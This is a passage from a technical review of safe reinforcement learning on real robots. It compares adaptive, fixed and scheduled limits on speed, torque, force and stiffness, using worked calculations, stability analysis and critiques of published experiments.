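Stachowicz and Levine aim to reduce failures enough for the car to learn well, but they do not claim to guarantee safety. They say that a full-scale autonomous vehicle would need a true safety constraint. RACER also requires designers to know a cautious range of actions before training begins.

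### Whether the predicted risks are real

RACER's limit is only as reliable as its critics' predictions of the worst tenth of outcomes. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested such predictions in 33 training runs on three small video games. The runs used three algorithms, including C51, which uses bins as RACER does.

Prasad restarted the game from each tested state 2,000 times for each of the two actions with the highest predicted returns, then compared the real returns with the predicted ones to see whether the actions really differed in risk. The test refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted differences, depending on the algorithm and game. Choosing actions by their predicted CVaR in these states sometimes helped and sometimes did significantly worse than chance. The false predictions formed early in training, and using an ensemble did not fix them.

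The audit would have confirmed real risks if the critics had predicted them. In a simple game that Prasad built, where every gamble was visible and had a known size, it confirmed 97% of the predictions. The three video games had few real differences in risk between actions, so most of the predicted differences had to be false. A car whose chance of rolling over rises with its speed may be more like the simple game.

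Another reason not to apply the result directly to RACER is that Prasad compared predictions with the randomness of the game itself, so caution due to a lack of data counted as an error. RACER is designed to produce that kind of caution. Still, nobody appears to have run a similar test on RACER's critics by restarting the simulated car many times from the same state at different speeds. This would show whether the limit rises because the risk is low or because the critics have underestimated it.

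### Systems since 2024

No later system appears to have reused RACER's speed limit. Researchers have applied its components to other controls or trained fast cars with different safeguards.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the average CVaR from an ensemble of critics that predict return distributions. They measured epistemic uncertainty by the standard deviation of the critics' CVaRs, and combined each critic with a fixed random network to keep the critics from agreeing about unfamiliar situations. Higher uncertainty tightens a safety filter rather than lowering a general speed limit. The filter uses a model of the car's motion to correct commands that would bring it too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road, so it can be strict at a confusing junction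 and lenient on the road after it. They tested the system only in simulation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) similarly uses uncertainty to adjust how much slack the controller has.

Unlike RACER, which sets a single limit for every state, *SPAARS* (2026) widens the range of actions separately for each state. The agent first explores only actions similar to those in a set of demonstrations, so it cannot exceed the joint torques that the demonstrator used. Later, it can use the full range in states where its critic predicts an advantage over the restricted actions. However, this decision depends on expected benefit, not risk, and the protection is weaker if the demonstrations were unsafe.

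In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) had a learning agent correct a conventional controller on physical race cars. The agent could lower the controller's speed by at most 0.5 m/s or raise it by at most 2 m/s, and these limits stayed constant. The permitted angle between the car and its reference path did change, increasing after each successful lap and decreasing by the same amount when the car left the track. If the car exceeded the angle, the conventional controller took over and steered it back.

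This rule responds to measured results, as Held and colleagues' torque limit did, but it needs no estimate of damage. After 20 minutes of training, the car reached more than 6.5 m/s and cut lap times by up to 11.5% compared with the best earlier method. Part of that success came from starting with a controller that could already drive, whereas RACER had no such controller. Hildisch and colleagues did not present the adaptive angle as a way to set the speed, and a car at a safe angle could still be going too fast.

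*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) changes how the critic values a collision. Its tenth-scale car learns on an indoor track with a fixed maximum speed, and a separate controller frees it after a collision. Most learning methods treat a collision as the end of the run, so the critic assigns no value to any driving afterwards. If the car can recover in two seconds, this greatly overstates the loss. With 20 commands a second and a γ of 0.99, a two-second delay should reduce the value of later driving by about 33%, not 100%. ReBound reduces the value only for the delay, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the speed at impact.

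On the real car, ReBound learned to drive faster than methods that treated collisions as final. RACER's simulated runs also ended at each failure, so its estimate of the worst tenth of outcomes may have been too pessimistic for a car that can recover quickly. Correcting this would let a speed limit based on CVaR rise sooner, but it would also remove some protection early in training, when the penalty for speed at impact might be the only part of the reward that reflects damage to the car.

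## Fixed low limits and scheduled limits as the alternative

Held and colleagues' torque limit and RACER's speed limit both did better than a high limit or no limit at all. Fixed low limits and scheduled limits would be harder to outperform. Neither relies on an estimate of risk, so a bad estimate can't affect it. Robots that handle delicate parts already learn under rules like these.

### A constant cap on contact force

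Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to push memory cards into a motherboard, assemble a shelf and thread a timing belt over pulleys. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns from camera images on the real robot, and a person can take over at any moment. In most tasks, the policy picks a new target for the robot's hand ten times a second. A faster controller, running 1,000 times a second, then pulls the hand towards the target like a damped spring:

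F = k_p · e + k_d · ė + F_ff + F_cor.

Here e is the gap between the hand's position and its target, ė is the rate at which the gap changes, k_p is the stiffness of the spring and k_d is its damping. F_ff is any force the system commands directly, and F_cor compensates for forces from the arm's own motion.

The first term can become dangerous during contact. Suppose an early, nearly random action puts the target 10 cm below the surface of the motherboard. The hand can't reach it, so the spring keeps pushing. With an illustrative stiffness of 1,000 N/m, it pushes with 1,000 × 0.10 = 100 N, about the weight of a 10 kg load. Luo and colleagues therefore cap the gap:

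|e| ≤ Δ, so the spring force is at most k_p · Δ.

If Δ is 1 cm, the spring pushes with at most 10 N, however far away the policy puts the target.

Cutting the stiffness to 100 N/m would also give 10 N in this example, but it would make the arm inaccurate. If friction resists the hand with 2 N, the stiff spring stops 2 mm short of the target and the soft one stops 2 cm short, which is too far off to fit a memory card. Capping the gap keeps the spring stiff for small movements and limits the force only when the target is far away.

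The 10 N figure applies to a steady push and excludes damping. If the controller calculates ė from successive capped gaps, the gap can change by at most 2Δ per cycle, so the damping force is at most 2 · k_d · Δ · f, where f is the number of cycles per second. With k_d at 60 N·s/m, this limit is 1,200 N, too loose to protect anything. The real damping force is usually far smaller (6 N at a hand speed of 0.1 m/s) and mostly opposes the motion. But a moving arm also carries momentum into a collision, so the force on impact can exceed 10 N.

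The cap on the gap also doesn't restrict forces that the policy commands directly, as it does when whipping a block out of a Jenga tower or flipping an object in a pan.

The contact tasks show that a robot can learn precise work under a constant cap. The final policies succeeded in 100% of trials after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, or 6 hours for the timing belt. They were also faster than policies trained to imitate a similar amount of human data. For example, inserting a memory card took 4.8 seconds instead of 8.3.

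Besides the cap, each of these tasks had the protection of about 20 initial demonstrations and an operator who intervened most often at the start of training. The experiments do not separate the effect of the cap from the effect of this help. The memory card task also shows how narrow the range of workable constants can be, because slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper and too little leaves it half inserted.

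A designer can also restrict the robot's movements before learning starts on the real machine. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, first used a rough simulator to train a decoder, a network that turns a small set of abstract choices into movements of a two-armed mobile robot. The training penalised large actions, abrupt changes, collisions and excessive force. On the real robot, the decoder stayed fixed and the agent learned only which choices to make.

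They trained the robot for 50 minutes on each of four tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard and sweeping rubbish into a bag.

| Method | Safety violations in training, all four tasks | Successes in 40 final trials |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 5 | 33 |
| SERL, learning from scratch with the robot's ordinary actions | 45 | 0 |
| RLPD, using data from a simulated version of the task | 130 | 9 |

The restricted actions made early training safer and helped the robot learn. However, SLAC's actions also last longer than ordinary ones, and each part of an action mainly affects one thing, such as the position of the base. Both features make learning easier, so the penalties on force and large actions may explain only part of the difference. None of the methods had an adaptive limit.

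### Step sizes that shrink with success

Low limits can improve exploration, although a common objection is that they slow it. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to insert pegs, screw in table legs and slide a drawer into place. Their policy outputs small changes to the position and angle of the hand. They found that small steps significantly improved exploration, while large steps led to wild motions and the robot failed to learn. They report this as a practical observation, without success rates for each step size.

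A rough calculation suggests why. If an untrained policy takes 100 independent 2 cm steps in random directions, the hand typically ends up about 20 cm from its start, still near the object. With 10 cm steps, it would drift about a metre and spend most of its time touching nothing. Yin and colleagues also found that the arm tolerated larger movements at the wrist, where they have local effects, than at the base, where they swing the whole arm. This is a reason to give each joint or direction its own limit. Held and colleagues instead applied a single torque limit to all seven joints.

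The steps were smaller still on the real arm, where the scale fell from 0.02 to 0.01 in the horizontal directions and to 0.002 in the vertical direction, presumably in metres. The controller works like a spring, so the force grows with the gap between the hand and its target. If each new target is set relative to the hand's current position and the stiffness is 1,000 N/m, a target 2 mm below a hand resting on a table produces 2 N of force, compared with 20 N for a target 2 cm below it. Because the scale only multiplies the policy's output, an unusually large output can still produce a larger step. A separate clip on the gap limits the force.

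The step size shrank gradually, depending on whether the policy was still succeeding at the task. Yin and colleagues warn that clipping the actions to a smaller range creates discontinuities that can make training collapse. They also applied torque limits only on the real arm, not in simulated training, because clipped torques distorted the relationship between the policy's actions and the arm's movements. The same problem could affect a hard limit that falls suddenly during training, as Held and colleagues' limit can after a bad batch.

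This is a scheduled limit, but it moves in the opposite direction from a limit meant to protect a robot early in training. All the reinforcement learning happened in simulation, where early failures did no damage, so the steps didn't have to be small until the policy reached the real arm. SATA, the walking robot's training method, instead raised its torque limits in simulation. A robot that learns on real hardware would need small steps from the start, and if small steps also help it explore, there may be little reason to enlarge them.

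On the real arm, the final policies succeeded in 85% of trials with the peg, 56% with the table leg and 15% with the drawer. Policies that imitated 100 human demonstrations succeeded in about 2%. With the peg, 22% of trials succeeded on the first try, so most successes came after at least one failed attempt. A robot can try again only if the failed attempt didn't break anything. Gentle steps probably help prevent such damage, although these figures don't isolate the effect of step size.

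### Limits on corrections to an existing controller

Some systems begin with a controller that can already do part of the task and learn only a correction to it. The robot then carries out

a = a_b + a_r,

where a_b is the action of the existing controller, called the base policy, and a_r is the learned correction. The designer can limit the correction instead of the whole action. If the base policy commands 0.10 m/s and the correction cannot exceed 0.02 m/s in either direction, the robot moves at between 0.08 and 0.12 m/s even if the correction is completely untrained. Hildisch and colleagues' race car used constant bounds like these. They do not protect against mistakes by the base policy, and they prevent the agent from fixing any mistake that needs a larger correction.

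Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, limited when the corrections apply. Their robot uses the base policy alone where that policy's uncertainty is below a threshold τ, and adds the correction elsewhere. They measured uncertainty either by the distance to the nearest state in a dataset or by the disagreement within an ensemble of base policies. The threshold falls as training continues:

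τ = U · e^(−step / decay rate).

U is the starting value of the threshold τ. If U is 1 and the decay rate is 100,000 steps, τ is 0.37 after 100,000 steps and 0.05 after 300,000. At first, the corrections apply only in the least familiar states, and eventually they apply everywhere. The threshold depends only on how long training has run, so it keeps falling even if the corrections are still poor.

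Dodeja and colleagues wanted the robot to learn from fewer trials, but their rule could make early training more dangerous. It lets an untrained correction act first in the states where the base policy is least certain, and it doesn't limit the correction's size. Kahn and colleagues' robot, by contrast, slowed down where its predictions were uncertain.

In simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate dipped while the corrections were still exploratory, then rose. The method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including Policy Decorator, an earlier method that limits the size of corrections and phases them in on a schedule. These comparisons measured task performance, so they do not show which method would damage a real robot less.

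A penalty can also keep corrections small. WHIRL, a system for a 16-joint robot hand on an arm, comes from a separate group, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*. It learns corrections to a policy that imitates 15 to 30 human demonstrations. Its training maximises the predicted return minus

α_arm · ‖Δa_arm‖² + α_hand · ‖z_hand‖².

Δa_arm is the correction to the arm, and z_hand is the correction to the hand. The hand correction combines three coordinated finger movements instead of changing all 16 joints separately. The two α values set the strength of the penalties, which keep early corrections small and are meant to relax once the robot performs the task stably. But the designers fix the schedule for each task before training, so they have to guess when that will happen.

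In a simple case where each unit of correction raises the predicted return by g, the best correction has size g / (2α). Relaxing the penalty by halving α doubles the correction, but so does doubling g. A critic that wrongly predicts a large benefit can therefore produce a large correction despite the penalty, just as a large task reward could outweigh Kahn and colleagues' speed penalty.

WHIRL also predicts when the human operator will take control and discourages actions likely to lead to that. On a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of recent steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a version without the predictive model. Early in training, the full system briefly did worse. The designers suggest that the predictive model helps only once it has enough data. They ran each version once, with the same operator, so the early difference could be due to chance.

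If their explanation is right, the robot at first has to rely on simpler protection from the operator, the demonstrations and the small corrections. The ablation experiments removed the predictive model or the policy's use of the takeover predictions, but kept the penalty schedule, so they don't show how much the schedule helped.

### An illustrative comparison

Held and colleagues' measure of expected damage, p_u · T_lim, gives a rough way to compare an adaptive torque limit with constant ones. Suppose the most damage the designer will accept, D_safe, is 0.5 N·m and the adaptive rule adds 0.13 to the unsafety rate in case the next policy is worse:

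T_lim = 0.5 / (p_u + 0.13).

This leaves out the allowance for a new torque limit and the 5% cap on increases. The table shows a policy as its unsafety rate falls from 0.8 to 0.05.

| Unsafety rate | Damage, limit fixed at 3 N·m | Damage, limit fixed at 0.5 N·m | Adaptive limit (N·m) | Damage, adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
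| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 2.78 | 0.14 |

The adaptive limit is much safer than the fixed high limit at the start, and slightly less safe than the fixed low limit throughout the first stage. The gap with the low limit then widens, and in the last row the adaptive limit allows 5.6 times as much expected damage. If all five stages last equally long, the total expected damage is 5.25 for the high limit, 1.53 for the adaptive limit and 0.875 for the low limit. The adaptive limit's total is 71% lower than the high limit's and 75% higher than the low limit's.

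The rule sets a limit above 0.5 N·m whenever the unsafety rate is below 0.87, so a constant limit of 0.5 N·m does less expected damage over that whole range, even if the failure rates differ from those in the table. A designer who cares only about damage therefore has no reason to raise the limit.

Raising the limit improves performance. By the last row, the adaptive arm can use 5.6 times as much torque as the arm with the fixed low limit. If friction and gravity are negligible, the time a joint needs to turn through a given angle, starting and ending at rest, is proportional to 1/√torque, so the adaptive arm could make the same movement in about 42% of the time the other arm needs. If a task requires 1 N·m, the arm with the fixed low limit can never do it, but the adaptive rule allows that much torque once the unsafety rate falls to 0.37.

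A schedule could produce the same results as the adaptive rule if its designer correctly predicted how fast the policy would improve. But if the policy improved more slowly than predicted, the schedule might reach 2.78 N·m while the robot was still unsafe half the time. The expected damage would then be 1.39, almost three times the allowance, while the adaptive rule would have kept the limit at 0.79 N·m and the expected damage at 0.40. A schedule that advances only after task success would avoid some of this danger, but a robot can complete its task and still hit things on the way.

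Good pre-training also makes a constant limit more attractive. If the designer is confident that the robot will never be unsafe more than 30% of the time, a constant limit of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 N·m satisfies the constraint from the first batch. The adaptive rule includes a safety margin, so it doesn't allow that much torque until the unsafety rate falls below 0.17. For an arm like this, the constant limit could perform better early in training, but the adaptive limit would be safer. The constant limit relies on the rate staying at or below 30%, and the robot could exceed that in its new environment.

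### If the limit changes the failure rate

The table assumes that the robot has the same unsafety rate under every limit, which is unlikely. A weak arm may lack the torque to bring a tipping cup upright quickly, which leaves the cup in an unsafe position for longer. In the first row, the fixed low limit would do more expected damage than the adaptive one if the robot's unsafety rate under the low limit were 0.87 instead of 0.80. In the last row, that rate would have to be above 0.28 instead of 0.05. This would require a large difference between the two arms, but it is possible if only one of them can recover from a mistake.

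If damage is proportional to torque, a robot could fail constantly under the fixed low limit and still stay within the allowance. But a robot that falls over because its legs are too weak can do a lot of damage at very low torque.

A low limit could also make the robot learn more slowly, so it spends longer in the stages when it fails often. If every stage lasted 75% longer under the fixed low limit, the total expected damage would be the same as under the adaptive limit. Small steps sped up learning in Yin and colleagues' simulated tasks, which suggests that whether a low limit slows learning depends on the task.

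The assumption may also make the higher limits look safer than they are. Held and colleagues found that their robot had more trouble correcting small errors at high torque, so its unsafety rate might fall more slowly under a limit of 3 N·m than the table shows. The adaptive limit could have the same problem as it rises.

An experiment could measure these effects. Three robots would start with the same policy and the same low limit. The limit would stay fixed for the first robot, rise on a schedule for the second, and change with measured risk for the third. The experimenters would count real damage, such as spilled almonds or broken parts, until each robot reached a set level of skill. They would also have to record whether the robot with the fixed limit reached that level at all.

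## A force limit that shrinks on contact

A fixed low force limit protects a robot during contact, but it also slows the robot when nothing is in the way. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) avoids this slowdown in a small industrial arm that learns to insert electrical connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. The arm's force limit is high while it moves freely and shrinks when a sensor in the wrist measures a contact force.

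The rule doesn't need a trained network or a record of past failures, so it works the same way from the first trial on.

### How contact lowers the limit

Ten times a second, the system sets target speeds or forces for the robot's hand. A faster controller, running 500 times a second, turns these targets into forces and torques. The limit caps each of them separately before they reach the motors. For one direction, the limit is

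F_lim = α(F) · F_max.

Here F is the size of the measured contact force and F_max is the limit in free space. The factor α is 1 when there is no contact and falls as F rises. Stranghöner and colleagues suggest

α(F) = α_min + (1 − α_min) · e^(−F/θ),

where α_min sets a floor under the limit and θ sets how quickly the limit falls towards it.

One collision test used an F_max of 30 N. With α_min at 0.12 and θ at 1.70 N, the limit would be 30 N without contact and 18.3 N at a measured force of 1 N, so the arm could still push quite hard during a light touch. The limit would drop to 5 N at a measured force of 5 N and would never fall below 3.6 N.

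### Whether the limit settles

The rule creates a feedback loop. Pressing on a surface raises the measured force, which lowers the limit, which lowers the force, which raises the limit again. To analyse the loop, Stranghöner and colleagues assume rigid contact, so that the next measured force equals the force the controller has just commanded. If the controller always uses the full limit, then

F_next = α(F) · F_max.

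The force stops changing at the fixed point F*, where F* = α(F*) · F_max. With F_max at 30 N, a designer who wants the force to settle at 5 N needs α(5) = 5/30 = 1/6. Solving the exponential formula for θ gives

θ = F* / ln[(1 − α_min) / (F*/F_max − α_min)].

A fixed point is useful only if the force approaches it. Suppose the force differs from F* by a small error ε. On the next step,

F_next ≈ F* + α′(F*) · F_max · ε,

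where α′ is the slope of α. Each step multiplies the error by α′(F*) · F_max, so the error shrinks if

|α′(F*)| · F_max < 1.

The slope is negative, so the force alternates above and below F*. For the exponential formula, the size of the multiplier is (F* − α_min · F_max) / θ.

With α_min at 0.10, θ is 1.92 N and the multiplier is (5 − 3) / 1.92 = 1.04, so small errors grow. Raising α_min to 0.12 lowers θ to 1.70 N and the multiplier to (5 − 3.6) / 1.70 = 0.82, so small errors shrink. The multiplier falls to 1 when α_min is about 0.104. Stranghöner and colleagues do not state what value of α_min they used.

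The table follows both versions from the first moment of contact, when the controller is still using the full 30 N.

| Step | Force with α_min = 0.10 (N) | Force with α_min = 0.12 (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Eventually | Alternates between 3.9 and 6.6 | 5.0 |

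At 500 steps a second, the version with α_min at 0.10 would make the arm vibrate 250 times a second.

Without a floor (α_min = 0), the multiplier simplifies to ln(F_max/F*), so the force settles only if F_max is less than about 2.7 times F*. With limits of 30 N and 5 N, the multiplier is 1.79. The force would alternate between almost zero and almost 30 N, and the arm would hammer the surface instead of touching it gently.

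The real controller also smooths its signals, which can stabilize the loop. If each new force were the average of the old force and the formula's output, the multiplier for α_min = 0.10 would change from −1.04 to 0.5 − 0.52 = −0.02, and the error would disappear almost at once. Requiring a multiplier with magnitude below 1 in the original analysis is therefore cautious, at least for simple smoothing like this.

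### What the force bound covers

Stranghöner and colleagues say the limit provably bounds interaction forces during exploration. Because α never exceeds 1, the commanded force never exceeds F_max, but a constant limit of 30 N would also guarantee that bound.

The analysis gives a stronger guarantee once contact has begun. With α_min at 0.12, the limit never rises above 6.8 N after the first step, as long as the contact is rigid and unbroken. With α_min at 0.10, it never rises above 8.7 N, even though it does not settle. The stability condition shows that the force converges to the chosen value, but the force can stay bounded without converging.

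Neither result covers the first impact. Before the arm touches anything, the measured force is zero, so the controller can use the whole free-space limit. The arm also arrives with momentum, which the limit can't remove after contact.

Connector training used lower limits than the collision test. The force limit fell from 7 N in free space to 2 N in contact, and the torque limit fell from 2 N·m to 0.4 N·m. Suppose the arm pushes with 7 N over a free distance of 1 cm. Ignoring friction and damping, it gains 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 J of energy. If it then hits a springy surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the peak force is √(2 × 0.07 × 10,000), or about 37 N. A constant limit of 2 N would reduce the energy to 0.02 J and the peak to 20 N. The higher free-space limit can therefore make an impact harder, although the real controller's speed targets and damping should soften the impact in both cases.

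The arm's limit can also rise again suddenly if the connector slips off an edge, because the measured force drops to zero and the full free-space limit returns. The arm can then speed up before its next impact. Each direction has its own limit, so pressing down on the connector housing does not reduce the force available for moving sideways until the sensor also measures a sideways force. Stranghöner and colleagues say that most of the contact force in their task was vertical and that they saw no problems from interactions between directions.

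*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (He and Deng, 2026) makes a narrower claim for a related system. The controller clips a gain, which affects how stiffly the arm moves, to a range chosen for each task. This guarantees that the gain stays in the range, but not that the contact force stays below its limit, because the force also depends on friction, alignment and the state of the contact. The policy receives the force limit as an input and has to learn to stay below it. In simulation, 85.8% of insertions succeeded without exceeding the limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a constant gain in the middle of the range. These results are from trained policies, so they don't show how often the force exceeded the limit during learning.

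### The collision test

To test their limit on the real arm, Stranghöner and colleagues commanded 20 N against a rigid stop. They set the free-space limit to 30 N, so the full 20 N was available before contact. They chose a settled force of 5 N. In 20 trials, the measured force came within 1 N of 5 N after 0.303 seconds on average. After settling, its average error was 0.004 N, with a standard deviation of 0.37 N.

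The calculation predicts the settled force well, but not the timing. With α_min at 0.12, the idealised force stays within 1 N of the target from the fourth step, about 8 milliseconds after contact. The real arm took nearly 40 times as long. Stranghöner and colleagues mention sensor noise and smoothing in the controller, which the simple recurrence leaves out. The arm and its gripper also bend, so the contact was not perfectly rigid.

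A brittle part can break in less than a third of a second. The paper concludes that the limit reduces the energy of impacts, but the averages it reports cover only when the force settles and how steady it is afterwards, not its peak or the impact energy. Measuring the peak force at several approach speeds would test the conclusion more directly.

### A comparison with a constant limit

Stranghöner and colleagues also compared their rule with a HIL-SERL-style limit, which restricts force at all times by capping the gap between the hand and its target. The torque-limit and RACER experiments lacked a comparison with a fixed low limit, and this one is closer to that.

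With the adaptive limit, 100% of attempts succeeded and took 4.5 seconds on average. With the HIL-SERL-style limit, 90% succeeded and the average was 5.2 seconds. All the failed attempts ran out of time.

However, a person steered the robot throughout this comparison to collect demonstrations for later training. A skilled operator avoids most of the collisions that an untrained policy would cause. The comparison therefore shows that the adaptive limit made the robot easier or quicker to operate, but it doesn't show whether the limit would reduce damage during autonomous exploration.

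The differences are also small. Each training run started with 20 demonstrations, and if each type of limit was also tested in 20 attempts, the difference in success would be two timeouts. Chance alone would then put both timeouts under the HIL-SERL-style limit about 24% of the time. The timeouts could also explain part of the difference in speed. If each counted as the full nine seconds allowed for an episode, the successful attempts with the HIL-SERL-style limit averaged about 4.8 seconds.

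It is also unclear how much force the constant limit allowed. If it was much stricter than the adaptive limit, the operator would have been slower for that reason. A fair comparison of safety would give both systems the same force limit during contact, let untrained policies explore without an operator, and record peak forces and damaged parts.

### Learning to insert connectors

After three hours of training, the complete system, SHaRe-RL, succeeded in 100% of its test insertions and took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for a human expert operating the arm. HIL-SERL succeeded in 65% and took 7.4 seconds. Stranghöner and colleagues trained each method only twice and tested it with 20 insertions.

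These results do not show how much the force limit helped. SHaRe-RL also used demonstrations, corrections from an operator and a sequence of movements that engineers designed in advance. Without the operator's corrections, its success rate fell to 45%. Stranghöner and colleagues also tested the system without several other parts, but not without the force limit. They reported success and speed rather than damage.

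The prepared sequence also made early training safer. A scripted motion lowered the connector until it touched the housing, and only then did the policy take over. The policy controlled two horizontal speeds and one rotation, so it could not drive the connector downwards at full force. For this task, handling the unprotected first impact was mainly up to the engineer who wrote the approach motion. A policy that also controlled the approach would depend much more on the free-space limit.

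### Reacting within a trial and between trials

Stranghöner and colleagues' force limit reacts during a collision. Held and colleagues' torque limit adjusted only at the end of a batch, which meant up to 50 seconds of motion on the new machine. An untrained policy can cause many collisions in that time.

The fast rule also avoids having to estimate risk from little data, as RACER and the robots of Kahn and colleagues had to early in training. A correctly calibrated force sensor gives meaningful readings from the start.

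But the contact rule reduces the force only once a collision has begun, and past collisions do not change its limits. If a policy hits the housing 100 times, the arm has the same free-space limit before the hundredth impact as before the first. After so many failures, Held and colleagues' rule would normally lower the torque limit for the next batch, which could make the next collision gentler.

A designer could combine the two rules, using a slow rule to lower F_max after several hard impacts and raise it again as the policy improved, and the fast rule to control the force during each contact. Lowering F_max from 7 N to 3.5 N would halve the energy the arm gains over a given free distance. With a settled force of 2 N, the lower limit would also make the feedback loop stable without a floor, since the multiplier would be ln(3.5/2) = 0.56. None of the experiments with these systems tested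 this combination.

### Learning to react to contact

The fast reaction can also be learned. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) trained a critic to predict when a robot arm would exceed a contact force of 30 N. The arm had to navigate a maze by touch, without a camera. It divided each planned movement into small steps, and the critic checked every step. If the predicted risk was too high, a recovery policy interrupted the movement.

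Unlike Stranghöner and colleagues, they counted violations during autonomous training, although only in simulation. Over 500 episodes, the arm exceeded 30 N an average of 165.6 times with Bresa and 271.1 times with an earlier version that checked the risk only once per planned movement. Bresa also completed the maze an average of 81.6 times, compared with 10.5 for the earlier version. The faster checks thus reduced violations by 39% and helped the robot learn, but the arm still exceeded the limit in about a third of episodes.

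Before it could offer any protection, Bresa's critic had to train on 50,000 simulated movements, of which 6,034 broke the force limit. That is about 36 times as many violations as in the training it was meant to make safer. This is acceptable in a simulator, but collecting the same data on a real arm could destroy the arm. A fixed formula such as Stranghöner and colleagues' does not need this data, although it cannot predict a collision before contact.

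A simpler limit, a fixed stiffness of 300 N/m, might have prevented many violations in the maze, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. The policy chose a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m, and each movement could place its target up to 3 cm away along each axis. A target 3 cm behind a wall produces a steady force of 30 N at the highest stiffness but only 9 N at the lowest.

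Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, trained a separate policy to yield on contact, then kept it fixed underneath other controllers. Without a force sensor, the policy computes how to move the joint targets back from a surface, using half a second of joint positions and commands. During training in simulation, the reward penalized contact force above a threshold and deviation from a desired force set at least 1 N below that threshold.

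If a surface has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and the threshold is 2 N, the training target is at most 2 mm inside the surface, even if the original command is 10 cm inside it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a two-armed robot that lifted a box while its hands received targets between 7.5 and 17.5 cm inside the box's sides. In simulation, the learned reflex kept the force on each palm at or below 2 N. The real robot lifted the box at every setting when it used the reflex, but with the ordinary controller it began to vibrate strongly at 17.5 cm and failed.

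The real robot had no force sensors, so the 2 N result comes only from simulation. The reflex also needs an input, set by the designer or a higher-level controller, that determines when it yields. Still, a designer can train the reflex before the main policy begins to learn on a real robot, so it could protect the robot from the first trial onward. Training the reflex in advance makes the penalty it learns from more likely to prevent early damage, but the penalty still does not guarantee a maximum force.

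### Lower stiffness and its limits

Several other systems reduce stiffness during contact instead of capping the force. In *OmniVIC* (2025), a vision-language model chooses a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 N/m, with lower values for contact. The model processes images about once a second, so it can prepare for an expected contact but is too slow to respond to a sudden one by itself. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) chooses stiffness and damping in a similar way and also uses live force measurements.

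Lower stiffness does not by itself bound the force, because a target far enough behind a wall still produces a large force. Stranghöner and colleagues make the same objection to learned stiffness, and *ContactRL* (2025) adds that changing stiffness and damping gives no formal guarantee about maximum force or kinetic energy.

Sometimes a robot needs to become stiffer on contact. In *Imp-ACT* (2026), a robot learned from demonstrations how stiff to be while wiping a surface. In one example, its stiffness in the direction of motion rose to an average of 377 N/m during contact and peaked at 554 N/m, while its stiffness in the other two directions stayed at 200 N/m. The added stiffness let the robot push through resistance along its path. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) also argues for raising stiffness when a task meets more resistance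 than expected.

A limit that always shrinks on contact would hinder such tasks, because the resistance the robot must overcome also lowers the limit. Connector assembly has the same problem at the end, when the part must snap into place. Stranghöner and colleagues scripted that final press as a separate step and skipped it in repeated training trials, so the policy could learn the delicate alignment under a low force limit.

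## When small actions are not safe actions

A limit on the size of an action protects a machine only if small actions are safer than large ones. Held and colleagues assumed this about torque. Stachowicz and Levine list a similar requirement as the first limitation of RACER, their system with the adaptive speed limit. RACER needs some region of the action space to be safe already. They say such a region is often easy to find, because the agent can do nothing, but that not every setting has one.

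A small car that gets no command to move rolls to a stop. Other machines need large actions just to stay out of trouble.

### A drone that cannot hover

A drone with a mass of 1 kg needs 9.8 N of thrust to hover. If its thrust limit is 8 N, it falls even at full power, and from a height of 2 m it hits the ground at 2.7 m/s. Tightening the limit to 4 N makes the crash worse, because the drone then hits the ground at 4.8 m/s, with about three times the energy.

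A limit slightly above the drone's weight can also be dangerous. With an 11 N limit, only 1.2 N is left to slow a descent, so a drone sinking at 2 m/s needs about 1.7 m to stop. With a 20 N limit, it needs 20 cm.

Suppose a designer applied Held and colleagues' rule to thrust, with a damage allowance of 5 N and no extra margins. A drone that is unsafe on 25% of timesteps gets a limit of 5 / 0.25 = 20 N. If it is unsafe on 60% of timesteps in the next batch, the limit falls to 5 / 0.6 ≈ 8.3 N and the drone can no longer hover. If it is then unsafe on every timestep, the limit falls to 5 N and stays there. The constraint is still satisfied, because the failure rate times the limit is 1 × 5 = 5 N, but the drone crashes on every flight.

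The margins would not prevent this, because Held and colleagues derived their allowance for a new limit only for cases where the limit increases. If the drone's policy draws its thrust from a normal distribution with a mean of 9.8 N and a standard deviation of 1 N, it almost never exceeds the old limit of 20 N, so the allowance is almost zero. But the new limit of 8.3 N would clip 93% of the policy's commands.

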